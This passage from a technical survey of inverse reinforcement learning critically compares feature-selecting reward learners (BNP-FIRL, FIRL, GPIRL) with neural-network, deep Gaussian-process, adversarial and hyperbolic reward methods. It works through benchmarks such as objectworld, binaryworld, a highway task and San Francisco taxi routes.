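4. For each atomic feature, propose a Poisson number of new conjunctions with mean α/M. Each contains only that atomic feature, with a random sign and a weight from the prior. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, ratio of new to old likelihood).
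5. For each weight, propose a nearby value and accept it with probability min(1, ratio of new to old likelihood times prior).

Steps 1 to 3 are Gibbs updates, which draw a variable directly from its distribution given all the others. The last two steps are Metropolis–Hastings updates, which propose a change and then accept or reject it.

A new conjunction always starts with one atomic feature, and step 3 has to add the rest one at a time. FIRL's search has the same limitation, which is why it can miss "pad" and "dry" when the expert wants exactly one of them. The sampler has a better chance because it readily accepts changes that make no difference to the likelihood. A "pad" feature that is useless on its own can remain, with a small weight, until the sampler adds "not dry" to it. But nothing guides the sampler towards that combination, and Choi and Kim did not test such a case.

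The main drawback is computation. Every change to the reward changes Q\*, so every likelihood evaluation requires solving the whole MDP. With 128 atomic features and four conjunctions, steps 1 to 3 involve 1,152 binary choices per sweep. A careful implementation can skip the many choices that leave the reward unchanged, such as the sign of an atomic feature excluded by x, but even a hundred planning problems per sweep is a lot for a method that needs many sweeps.

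In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) avoid this by sampling Q values and deriving the rewards from them, as in the later Q-based variational method. This does not transfer easily to BNP-FIRL. Arbitrary Q values imply an arbitrary reward for each state, while four conjunctions can produce at most 16 different rewards, however many states there are. A sampler that moved freely through Q values would almost never land on a reward function that the conjunctions can produce. Samplers that keep a structured reward still tend to plan inside the sampling loop. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) ran 100 Bellman updates per likelihood evaluation, and 500 sweeps took 134 seconds on a grid of only 100 cells, with the features already fixed.

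BNP-FIRL produces thousands of sampled rewards. Choi and Kim scored the average of these samples, although they had warned two years earlier that the posterior mean can contradict the expert. Sets of conjunctions of different sizes can't be averaged, so they displayed the features from the single most probable sample. The displayed features therefore belong to a different reward from the one they scored. This difference can matter because, according to *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the average matches the expert's actions significantly better than the most probable sample does.

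### Objectworld and the highway

Choi and Kim's objectworld is slightly simpler than the original because each object has one colour instead of two. The atomic features are again yes-or-no tests of distance against a threshold. The reward rule also has the same form, giving 1 near both colours, −2 near colour 1 only and 0 elsewhere.

They generated ten training grids and also tested each learned reward on ten new grids. When the expert acted optimally, BNP-FIRL's expected value difference was similar to GPIRL's and better than FIRL's. On this same task, BNP-FIRL needed only 4 composite features, while FIRL needed 21.

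In another set of runs, the expert took a random action 20 per cent of the time, and BNP-FIRL did better than both rivals. Choi and Kim conjecture that its likelihood is particularly robust to noise, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the likelihood from two other differences between BNP-FIRL and GPIRL. BNP-FIRL averages over many rewards, while GPIRL returns one. Also, a conjunction that applies to hundreds of cells cannot easily fit a single odd action, whereas a Gaussian process can change the reward in one small region of feature space. Neither method models this expert correctly, since both assume that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. A Gaussian-process reward with BNP-FIRL's likelihood would have been a useful control.

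On the simulated highway, the expert followed the same police rule as in the GPIRL experiments, with 31 atomic features and 200 steps of demonstration. BNP-FIRL again beat FIRL but did slightly worse than GPIRL, possibly in part because the features gave separate distances for police cars and police motorcycles, so no single conjunction expresses "near any police vehicle". Two conjunctions can express the rule if one penalizes speeding and the other gives an equal bonus for speeding when neither kind of police vehicle is near.

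*Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* independently compares BNP-FIRL with GPIRL on 16-by-16 grids with a random reward in every cell. BNP-FIRL predicted the expert's actions better when 30 per cent of moves did not go as intended. GPIRL predicted them better in a standard MDP where every move succeeded, and it was faster in every setting. Random rewards have no short logical description, so these grids are a hard test for conjunctions. Rewards that depend on how many features hold are also a hard test, and Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) used them in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue for neural networks.

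### A spurious feature that hardly mattered

The printed example is more informative than the scores. BNP-FIRL learned these four features on a 32-by-32 objectworld:

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | colour 1 within 3 and colour 2 within 2 |
| −11.53 | colour 1 within 3 and not colour 2 within 2 |
| −7.29 | colour 1 within 3 and not colour 2 within 2 and colour 3 within 9 |
| 0.51 | not colour 3 within 9 |

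"Within 3" means fewer than 3 cells away. The first two features are exactly the two rules in the true reward. The other two involve colour 3, on which the true reward does not depend. Adding up the weights that apply to each kind of cell gives:

| Kind of cell | True reward | Learned, colour 3 within 9 | Learned, colour 3 farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus: near colours 1 and 2 | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
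| Penalty: near colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The overall scale is irrelevant. If a bonus of 1 corresponds to 8.61, the penalty should be −17.2. The learned penalty is a little too severe near colour 3 and about a third too mild away from it.

The demonstrations provide little evidence about this difference, because an expert avoids the penalised cells in either case. The contrast may also have been rare. Choi and Kim do not give the number of objects, but *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) used 50 on a grid of the same size. With 50 objects in four colours and straight-line distances, a cell in the middle of the grid has about a 1 in 25 chance of being at least 9 cells from colour 3.

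The prior makes an irrelevant atomic feature unlikely to be used at all, but once it is used, it can easily appear in several conjunctions. Suppose there are 128 atomic features, two are in use, and β₁ = β₂ = 1. The odds against any particular third one are then 127 to 3, so it has to improve the likelihood about 42-fold to offset the prior. But there are 126 candidates, and one of them may fit a chance pattern in the data. Once in use, it is one of only three customers in the Indian buffet process, so the prior penalizes adding it to another conjunction only slightly. This would explain why colour 3 appears in two of the four features.

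A planner with this reward would rarely go wrong. If it had to cross either three penalised cells near colour 3 or five away from it, it would cross the five, since 5 · 11.02 is slightly less than 3 · 18.82. Under the true reward, it would then lose 10 instead of 6. But such choices arise only when the agent has to cross penalised ground. The bonus of 0.51 for avoiding colour 3 is also too small to distract it much. With γ = 0.9 and reliable moves, an agent would give up 0.51 on every step to reach a place up to 26 moves away where it could get 8.61 on every step.

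Expected value difference is therefore a weak test of whether the selected features are the right ones, even on new grids. Averaging over samples can hide the problem further, because different samples may contain different spurious features whose effects partly cancel. A person who reads only the most probable sample doesn't benefit from this cancellation, and might reasonably conclude that the expert cares about colour 3.

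### San Francisco taxi drivers

Choi and Kim also applied BNP-FIRL to real drivers. The data came from the CRAWDAD archive (2009), which holds GPS traces of about 500 taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area from May and June 2008. They selected 500 trips by 10 taxis, averaging 2.27 miles, and matched them to a map of 20,531 road segments. The 18 atomic features described the road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the road was one-way, and the turn angle.

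Each trip has its own destination and therefore its own MDP, but all trips share the same features and weights. Choi and Kim restricted the weights to negative values, so every feature adds a cost and the driver looks for the cheapest route. They trained on four-fifths of the trips, predicted the rest, and repeated this five times:

| Method | Turns predicted | Route distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
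| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| MaxEnt | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Weights from counting features in the data | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Bayesian IRL (MAP) on all atomic features | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| BNP-FIRL | 86.28% | 48.70% |

The large improvement over MaxEnt is hard to interpret because simple counting also outperformed MaxEnt. Bayesian IRL is the better baseline because it uses the same kind of expert model with a plain weighted sum of atomic features. Compared with Bayesian IRL, the conjunctions add 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for distance. If the errors of the two methods are independent, these gains are about 2.2 and 1.6 standard errors, so the gain on distance could well be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the shortest path comes from learning weights for the atomic features, which accounts for 14 of the 16 points gained on distance.

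FIRL and GPIRL are missing from the table because Choi and Kim found it difficult to adapt them to many MDPs with one shared reward. Expected value difference is also missing because the drivers' true reward is unknown. BNP-FIRL's most probable sample predicted 86.22 per cent of turns and 48.42 per cent of distance. In this case, at least, this readable reward predicted almost as well as the average.

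### Reading the nine features

That sample contains nine features:

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| −2.40 | hard left turn |
| −1.98 | highway, not secondary street, not below 20 mph, not soft right turn, not straight |
| −1.38 | above 40 mph |
| −0.41 | not highway, not one-way |
| −0.27 | highway |
| −0.24 | not straight |
| −0.21 | not below 20 mph, not two lanes, not one-way |
| −0.12 | 20–30 mph |
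| −0.11 | primary street |

Choi and Kim call these fairly intuitive, and several are. For example, drivers avoid hard left turns, and they avoid turning on a highway except to take a soft right onto an exit ramp.

The second feature is longer than it needs to be. If each road has one type, a highway is never a secondary street, and few highways have a limit below 20 mph, so "highway, turning, but not soft right" describes practically the same cases. The extra conditions hardly change the reward, so they are redundant rather than spurious. The prior penalizes them only weakly. The nine features use 11 of the 18 atomic features, so using an atomic feature is no longer unusual under the prior on x. Among those 11, the buffet process gives an atomic feature a 4/11 chance of joining a conjunction that already contains four others. One could remove such conditions automatically by dropping each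 in turn and checking whether the feature's value changes on any road.

Overlap between features is a more serious obstacle to reading the table, because the cost of a road is the sum of the costs of all the features that apply to it. Choi and Kim conclude that drivers prefer primary streets and roads with a 20–30 mph limit to highways and roads with a limit above 40 mph, which they attribute to the short trips. In this reward, however, the high cost of highways comes mainly from their speed limit. Driving straight along a two-lane, two-way primary street with a 20–30 mph limit costs 0.41 + 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.64. A one-way highway with a limit above 40 mph costs 1.65, consistent with their conclusion, but with a limit of 30–40 mph it would cost only 0.27.

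The small weights are also easy to misread. Because every weight is negative, the −0.11 for "primary street" means that primary streets are slightly worse than otherwise identical secondary streets, which have no penalty of their own, not that drivers like them. A straight run along a one-way secondary street with a 30–40 mph limit satisfies none of the nine conditions, so it has no penalty however many segments the driver covers, although Choi and Kim had assumed that every segment before the destination has one. A reader has to add up the weights for particular roads to notice this.

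## 2015 to 2018: Neural-network rewards and what sparse methods lose against them

BNP-FIRL's reward is a sum of conjunctions, and GPIRL's is a smooth function of the supplied features. In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced both with a neural network, which can approximate practically any function of its inputs if it is large enough. This approach, called deep IRL, has no feature-selection step, so it is a useful standard for methods that do. If a feature-sparse reward imitates the expert as well as a network's reward does, selecting features has not made the imitation worse.

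### Visit counts as an error signal

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a sum of its inputs, weighted by learned weights. Wulfmeier and colleagues used two hidden layers and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Their network takes the feature vector of one state and outputs that state's reward, and the same network scores every state.

They kept the MaxEnt model of the expert. To improve the log likelihood, the learner has to know how it changes with the network's weights θ, and the chain rule splits this into two factors:

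∂ log P(D | r) / ∂θ = Σₛ ( visits(expert, s) − visits(learner, s) ) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

The visits are average counts per path. The difference between them is the error signal: where the expert goes more often than the learner, the reward should rise. The other factor comes from backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight affects a network's output. One pass of the algorithm has four steps:

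1. Run the features of every state through the network to get the rewards.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for these rewards to get a policy.
3. Run the policy forwards from the start to get the learner's expected visits to each state.
4. Subtract these from the expert's visits, pass the differences back through the network, and adjust the weights.

If the network has one layer, r(s) = w·φ(s) and ∂r(s)/∂w = φ(s). The sum becomes the difference in feature expectations, μ(expert) − μ(learner), so linear MaxEnt is the one-layer case.

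Here is what the hidden layers add. Suppose an expert drives fast except near police, and a half-trained learner does not yet know this:

| Kind of state | Expert's visits | Learner's visits | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, far from police | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Fast, near police | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Slow, near police | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Slow, far from police | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In a linear reward, the weight on "fast" receives an update of 3 − 3 = 0 and the weight on "near police" receives −3 + 1 = −2. The learner therefore starts to avoid police cars at any speed, although the expert drives slowly near them more often than the learner does. A neural network can have a hidden unit that computes ReLU(fast + near police − 1), which is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The output weight of this unit receives −3, so the reward falls only where the driver drives fast near police.

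The error signal also adjusts the weights inside that unit, so the designer does not have to supply it. But the likelihood is no longer concave in the weights, so different random starts can lead to different rewards. The reward is also not feature-sparse. A feature drops out only if all its first-layer weights are zero, and the weight decay that Wulfmeier and colleagues used shrinks weights but, like the squared penalty in MMP, does not favour exact zeros.

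### Objectworld: selection costs nothing

On objectworld, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained on demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random, and scored each reward by expected value difference on the training grid and on new ones. GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it, whether the features were continuous distances or yes-or-no thresholds.

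They also added distractor colours. Both methods performed well, but the network overfitted slightly more as the number of distractors grew, which they attributed to its spare capacity. They omitted the figures for lack of space, so the size of the effect is unknown. They did not rerun BNP-FIRL, relying instead on Choi and Kim's finding that it performs about as well as GPIRL.

So on this task, a method that learns which features matter does at least as well as a network and needs fewer demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues argued for networks partly because of computing time. GPIRL needs more inducing points as the reward gets more complicated, whereas a network takes the same time to score a state regardless of how many demonstrations it learned from. They expected the extra demonstrations to matter little for robots that collect data by themselves, but they matter more when a person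 has to provide every demonstration.

### Binaryworld: a rule with nothing to select

Wulfmeier and colleagues then designed a harder benchmark, binaryworld. Each cell of a grid is randomly blue or red. Each state has nine binary features, which give the colours of the cell and its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reused the benchmark, describes a 32 by 32 grid where 30 per cent of moves go in a different random direction.

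The network clearly did best here, on the training grid and on new ones. GPIRL needed many more demonstrations, and BNP-FIRL did surprisingly badly.

A linear reward is very unlikely to work on this task. If the rewards are 1 and −1 and blue and red are equally likely, the best weighted sum of the nine features explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in the true reward. An agent maximizing that sum seeks as little blue as possible, which leads it to cells with no reward.

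GPIRL fails because its kernel is based on the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. But two different patterns with four blue cells differ in at least two cells, while a pattern with four and a pattern with five can differ in just one. The nearest neighbours of a good state therefore include bad states and no other good ones. Setting some relevance weights to zero cannot help, because all nine cells matter equally. With a weight of 4 on each cell, patterns one cell apart have a correlation of 0.135, low enough to allow opposite rewards, but patterns two cells apart have a correlation of only 0.018. GPIRL then has to learn the reward of each pattern almost separately. Consistent with this, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the learned rewards were right for some of the patterns GPIRL had encountered and inaccurate for those it had not.

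A network can represent the rule compactly because its hidden units can count. If n is the number of blue cells, four units are enough:

r = ReLU(n − 3) − 3 · ReLU(n − 4) + 3 · ReLU(n − 5) − ReLU(n − 6)

This gives 1 for n = 4, 2 − 3 = −1 for n = 5, and 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 for n = 6, and it stays at 0 for larger n. Each unit gives all nine cells the same weight, so what the learner learns from one pattern with four blue cells applies to every other pattern with four.

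### Does the rule need 512 conjunctions?

Wulfmeier and colleagues attributed BNP-FIRL's result to the number of conjunctions it would need, which they put at 2⁹ = 512, one for every pattern of nine cells. It needs fewer, because its reward is a weighted sum and a pattern that satisfies none of the conjunctions gets zero reward without one of its own. There are 126 ways to choose four blue cells out of nine and 126 ways to choose five, so 252 conjunctions reproduce the rule exactly. Since conjunctions may overlap, an even shorter list may exist.

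FIRL's tree has to place every pattern in a leaf, but a branch can end after six blue cells or six red ones, because the reward is then certainly zero. Such a tree needs 420 leaves: 252 for the patterns with a reward, 84 for the branches that end at six blue cells, and 84 for those that end at six red.

The correction halves the number but hardly improves BNP-FIRL's chances of success. With nine atomic features in use and α = 1, the expected number of conjunctions under its prior is about three. Its sampler also builds each conjunction one condition at a time, and short conjunctions are nearly useless here. For example, the average reward falls only from 0 to −0.05 when one particular cell is known to be blue. A conjunction needs all nine conditions to reliably identify good or bad states.

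Transfer would be a problem even for a perfect search. On a grid of 1,024 cells, each pattern appears about twice on average, and roughly one pattern in seven does not appear. A list of patterns from a single grid would therefore be incomplete, and a new grid will contain states that the list does not cover.

### One added feature makes the reward sparse again

Suppose the designer also supplies the number of blue cells, n. The reward then depends on one feature instead of nine, and every sparse method can express it briefly if the count comes with thresholds, as objectworld's distances do:

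- A linear reward needs three weights: 1 on "at least 4 blue", −2 on "at least 5" and 1 on "at least 6".
- BNP-FIRL needs two conjunctions: "at least 4 and not at least 5", and "at least 5 and not at least 6".
- FIRL needs a tree with four leaves.
- GPIRL can take n as a plain number, with a high relevance weight on n and weights of zero on the nine cells.

The thresholds matter for the linear reward. With n as a plain number, it still explains only 5 per cent of the variation.

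This argument is about what the methods can represent, not an experimental result, and it helps only a designer who suspects that the count matters. But objectworld gives the sparse methods this kind of help, because its features are the distances its reward rule uses. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied features are optimal for their benchmarks.

In a further experiment, the learner received only the object or colour on each cell, with no distances and no list of neighbours. The network had five layers, and the first two combined blocks of 3 by 3 cells, so that each reward depended on a block of 5 by 5. It needed more demonstrations than before, but its performance then approached what it had achieved with the ready-made features.

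Objectworld would be much harder for sparse methods in this form. If "within 3" means fewer than 3 cells away, as in Choi and Kim's version, "no colour 1 within 3" becomes a conjunction of 25 conditions, one for each cell in the block. The four readable features that BNP-FIRL learned on objectworld depended heavily on the distance thresholds it started with.

How much worse a sparse method performs than a network therefore depends on the feature dictionary, the set of features the designer supplies. The gap can be zero if the dictionary contains the quantities in the expert's rule. If it contains only the raw features from which those quantities are built, the gap can be large, and more demonstrations narrow it slowly because each one is informative about only a few patterns. A score on either benchmark depends on both the method and the dictionary.

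### Learning latent features instead of selecting given ones

A learner can also try to build the missing quantity for itself. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, did this by putting another Gaussian-process layer in front of GPIRL's. The new layer turns the supplied features x into a small number of latent features d, which have no names and no meaning fixed in advance:

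dₘ(s) = bₘ(x(s)) + noise, where each function bₘ has a GP prior

r(s) = f(d(s)), where f also has a GP prior

If one of the functions bₘ comes to resemble the number of blue cells, patterns with the same count lie close together in the latent space. The assumption that similar states have similar rewards is then true for d, although it was false for the nine colours. Jin and colleagues plotted two dimensions of the latent space for binaryworld and found that states with the same reward formed clusters, though the states were thoroughly mixed in the original features.

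The algorithm learns both layers together by maximising a lower bound on the log probability of the demonstrations. As in GPIRL, the bound includes the MaxEnt log likelihood and the GP's log density for the rewards at the inducing points. It subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned distribution over the latent layer and its prior, and a penalty for uncertainty about the latent features. The divergence penalises latent features that are more complicated than the demonstrations require. Inducing points in both layers keep the computation manageable.

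On binaryworld, GPIRL and the deep version both did well on the training grid, but the deep version did much better on new grids. One would expect this if GPIRL had learned individual patterns and the deep version had learned something like the count. The deep version also had a lower expected value difference than GPIRL on objectworld. On the simulated highway with the police rule, it had the lowest expected value difference and was the least likely to speed near police.

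Jin and colleagues compared their method only with GPIRL and linear methods, so their results do not show whether two GP layers need fewer demonstrations than a neural network. They gave this expected advantage as their main reason for preferring Gaussian processes.

Latent features also lack most of the advantages of selection. Each one can depend on every supplied feature. Jin and colleagues' example kernel has one weight shared by all features, so it cannot switch off a distractor as GPIRL's relevance weights can. Someone who wants to know what the expert cares about has to work out what a few unnamed quantities measure.

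### Guided cost learning

All of these methods solve the whole MDP on every pass, which requires a manageable number of states and known transition probabilities. A robot arm offers neither. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, extended deep MaxEnt rewards to this setting. They write the model with a cost c(τ) for each path τ, which is simply minus its total reward:

P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

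Z is the total of exp(−c(τ)) over all possible paths, and it is the part that nobody can compute for a real robot. Finn and colleagues estimate it from M sampled paths, where q(τ) is the probability density with which the robot's controller produces path τ:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the controller produces some paths more often than others. The estimate is poor unless the samples include low-cost paths, because these make up most of Z, and an arm that moves at random will practically never place a plate in a rack. The algorithm therefore improves the controller and the cost together:

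1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the resulting paths to the samples.
2. Adjust the cost network to lower the cost of the demonstrations and raise the cost of the sampled paths, with most weight on those that contribute most to Z.
3. Improve the controller for the new cost, and return to step 1.

The cost network takes positions and velocities as input, so nobody has to design features such as "the cup is upright". In the simulated tasks, it had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. Finn and colleagues argue that L1 and squared penalties are often insufficient for such networks, because individual weights have very different effects on the cost. They instead penalised how the cost changes over time. One penalty discourages abrupt changes from step to step, and the other discourages the cost from rising during a demonstration. Both restrict the cost without limiting how many features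 it depends on.

One experiment compared two cost functions on a real robot, which had to pour almonds from one cup into another after 25 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 84.7 per cent of attempts with a neural-network cost function and in none with an affine one, which replaced the network with a single linear layer.

The restriction on the reward therefore led to complete failure on this task, but the dictionary again contained raw features, in this case the gripper's position and velocity and points that another network had extracted from camera images. A linear cost function with hand-designed features for the cup's tilt and its position over the target might have done much better, but Finn and colleagues did not test one.

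The network's cost was also less reusable than the 84.7 per cent success rate suggests. The algorithm had trained those controllers together with the cost, for the same cup positions as in the test. When Finn and colleagues used a finished cost to train a new controller, the success rate fell to 34 per cent, although both procedures succeeded every time on the easier task of placing a plate in a rack. They concluded that on complex tasks the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. This weakens the case for using a network to learn a reward that carries over to new situations, but it does not show that a sparse reward would carry over better.

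### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned whether a learner that only has to imitate needs a reward. Their analysis uses the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. They proved that learning a reward by MaxEnt IRL and then optimising a policy for it amounts to looking for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where the restrictions on the reward determine how closeness is measured.

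If the reward must be linear with bounded weights, closeness to the expert means a small distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The learner may then differ from the expert in any way the features do not capture. Ho and Ermon conclude that linear rewards generally fail to reproduce the expert unless someone designs the features very carefully. With no restriction on the reward, the learner has to match the occupancy measure exactly. This is not useful with a finite set of demonstrations, because the learner could then never do anything the expert did not do in them.

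GAIL, their method, lies between these extremes. It trains a second network, the discriminator D(s, a), to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not from the expert. The learner treats log D(s, a) as a cost and adjusts its policy to reduce it, and the two networks take turns. For a perfectly trained discriminator,

D(s, a) = ρ(learner) / ( ρ(learner) + ρ(expert) )

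If the learner does something three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the cost is −0.29. If the expert does it three times as often as the learner, D is 0.25 and the cost is lower, at −1.39, so the learner shifts towards that behaviour. The discriminator takes the raw state and action as input, so no one has to list features. In Ho and Ermon's tests, GAIL nearly always outscored methods with linear costs.

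But GAIL does not produce a reward that anyone could inspect. When the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, so every action has the same cost. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) classifies adversarial imitation separately from IRL because IRL traditionally aims to recover an explicit reward.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) changed the discriminator so that a reward remains at the end. In this method, known as AIRL, the discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and it has a fixed form:

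D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s) )

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the learner's policy, and g and h are neural networks. When the learner matches the expert, D is ½, which means that f = log π(a | s). In the MaxEnt model, log π(a | s) is Q(s, a) − V(s). If action a always leads from s to the same next state s′, this equals

r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The two expressions for f match when g is the true reward r and h is the value function V. The learner can then keep g and discard h, which depends on the environment's layout and on how actions work in it. The reward is still determined only up to a constant, because adding c to r and c/(1 − γ) to V leaves the expression unchanged. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes the reward as identified up to a constant when the true reward depends only on the state.

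According to *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), the separation also requires the learner to observe the next state, which is not feasible in many problems with recorded data or incomplete observations. When it can't, the learner has to use a reward that also depends on the action, and that reward may not hold if the effects of actions change.

"Robust" in the title refers to changes in the transition probabilities, not to the choice of features. If a charging pad always stands on a red tile in training, separating g from h does not help determine whether the reward depends on the pad or the tile.

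GAIL, AIRL and guided cost learning are still common baselines. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with all three and gives each a small reward network with two hidden layers of 16 units.

### Linear and neural rewards in recent work

More recent researchers have continued to learn or enlarge the dictionary. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) matches the expert's expected features, which guarantees good imitation only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Nobody can generally ensure this without inside knowledge of the reward, so the method learns the features from data with techniques intended to distinguish many kinds of behaviour.

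He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead enlarge the feature dictionary by hand. They model fraudsters who choose payments one at a time and respond to the outcome of the last one. A neural network chooses the payments, but the reward is linear so that an analyst can trace how much each feature contributes. He and colleagues add products of features so that the same action can count differently in different situations. One product equals 1 when the system has just rejected a payment as risky and the fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device.

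This is the same remedy as adding the count to binaryworld, and it requires the same foresight. He and colleagues penalise the squares of the weights and cap their size, which keeps the weights small but does not select among them. Their sequences improved fraud detectors more than sequences from rival generators did. This result supports the system as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of using a linear reward instead of a neural one.

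Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did run linear MaxEnt and deep MaxEnt IRL on the same tasks, along with a new kind of reward. It depends on the distance between a state's features and a learned point θ:

r(s) = −½ · distance(φ(s), θ)²

Rusu and colleagues measured distance both in ordinary space, where each feature contributes separately, and in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the effect of one feature depends on the others. On objectworld with 50 objects, the hyperbolic rewards had a lower expected value difference than the linear and neural rewards, on both the training grids and new ones.

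The hyperbolic reward, with one parameter per feature, beat a network in the 2026 comparison, but it cannot express objectworld's rule. It has a single peak at θ, and if two feature vectors both score above some level, so does the point halfway between them. Under the true rule, a cell at distance 1 from colour 1 and distance 2 from colour 2 has a reward of 1, and a cell at distances 4 and 10 has a reward of 0. The halfway point, at distances 2.5 and 6, has a reward of −1, lower than both. A neural network can represent this rule, and one matched GPIRL on objectworld in 2015 once it had enough demonstrations. The network in the 2026 comparison probably had too little data or training, so its score is a poor guide to how much a sparse or simple reward loses against a good network.

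Rusu and colleagues also modelled visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The 15 features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. A hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the visitors' paths best, ahead of a neural network with 1,601. But there were only 18 paths for training and four for the final test. Networks are good at representing interactions, yet the fitted one showed practically none between exhibits, which again suggests that it had learned little.

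The hyperbolic reward has only 15 parameters, one for each feature, but it depends on every feature. Setting a parameter to zero would not remove its feature, because the distance from θ would still grow as that feature moved away from zero. An L1 penalty on these parameters would therefore not select features.

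## 2024 to 2026: Selecting features automatically for robots and language models

All the sparse methods described so far depend on features that a designer supplies, and a method's success can depend on a single well-chosen feature, such as the number of blue cells in binaryworld. Two papers from 2024 generate candidate features by formula instead. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) multiplies state variables together and keeps the few products that best predict how probable each demonstration is. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) revises the method for simulated robots and compares it with neural-network rewards.

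### Polynomials of the state

A robot's state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities. In the original method, the candidate features are these numbers, their squares and the products of any two of them. A state with d variables gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, so a cart that balances a pole, which has four variables, has 14. The robot version adds products of three variables, so a robot with 17 variables has 1,139 candidates and one with 27 has 4,059.

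Squares and products reveal differences that the averages of the state variables miss. If an expert always drives at speed 1 and a learner alternates between 0 and 2, their average speeds are equal, but their average squared speeds are 1 and 2. A learner that matches the expert on every quadratic candidate has the same means, variances and covariances for all the state variables. If selection drops a candidate, the statistics that depend on it are no longer guaranteed to match.

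Products can also express some interactions, such as "fast and near police," which is the product of two yes-or-no features. Sharp thresholds are harder to express because a low-degree polynomial changes smoothly.

### Ranking the candidates

In the MaxEnt model with deterministic actions, the log probability of a path τ is its total reward minus a constant:

log P(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ) − log Z

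Here φⱼ(τ) is the total of feature j along the path. Anyone who knew the log probabilities could look for features that predict them. Baimukashev and colleagues estimate them from the demonstrations:

1. Place a small bell curve on every recorded state and add up the curves. This kernel density estimate is high where the expert spends a lot of time.
2. Use the density to give each demonstrated path a log probability.
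3. Add up each candidate feature along each path.
4. Rank the candidates by how strongly these totals correlate with the log probabilities.
5. Keep the top few and fit their weights with the usual MaxEnt loop, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy on each pass.

For step 2, the original method multiplies the densities of the states on the path, as if they were independent. The robot version uses pairs of consecutive states:

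log P(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σₜ ( log p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log p(sₜ) )

Step 4 uses the F-statistic. For N paths and a correlation of r,

F = (N − 2) · r² / (1 − r²)

With 150 paths, a correlation of 0.5 gives an F of 49 and a correlation of 0.2 gives an F of 6, so ranking features by F is the same as ranking them by absolute correlation. This ranking requires no planning, whereas FIRL and BNP-FIRL solve planning problems throughout their search.

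The test is fast, but it looks at each candidate separately, so near-duplicates can fill the list. For example, if speed predicts the log probability, so does speed multiplied by anything nearly constant. With so many candidates, irrelevant ones can also pass by chance. If all 1,139 were irrelevant, about 57 would still pass a test at the 5 per cent level.

### Does frequent behaviour reveal what the expert values?

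The ranking assumes that more probable paths have more reward. The full formula for the log probability shows when this fails. Without discounting, the MaxEnt expert produces a path of states and actions with log probability

log P(τ) = log p(s₁) − V(s₁) + Σₜ r(sₜ) + Σₜ ( log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + V̄(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) )

where V̄(s, a) is the average value of the states that action a can lead to.

The term V(s₁) is constant only for paths with the same start, but the demonstrations in both papers start from random states. Suppose a robot always goes straight to its charging pad and stays there. In ten steps, it spends nine on the pad if it starts one tile away and six if it starts four tiles away. If all starts are equally common, these two paths are equally probable. Time on the pad is then uncorrelated with the log probability, even though it is the only feature in the robot's reward.

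The original method's product of state densities avoids this mistake because it gives a higher score to paths that spend more time on the pad, where the robot spends most of its time. This doesn't mean the product estimates path probabilities better. If every route passes through one long corridor, time in the corridor also raises the score.

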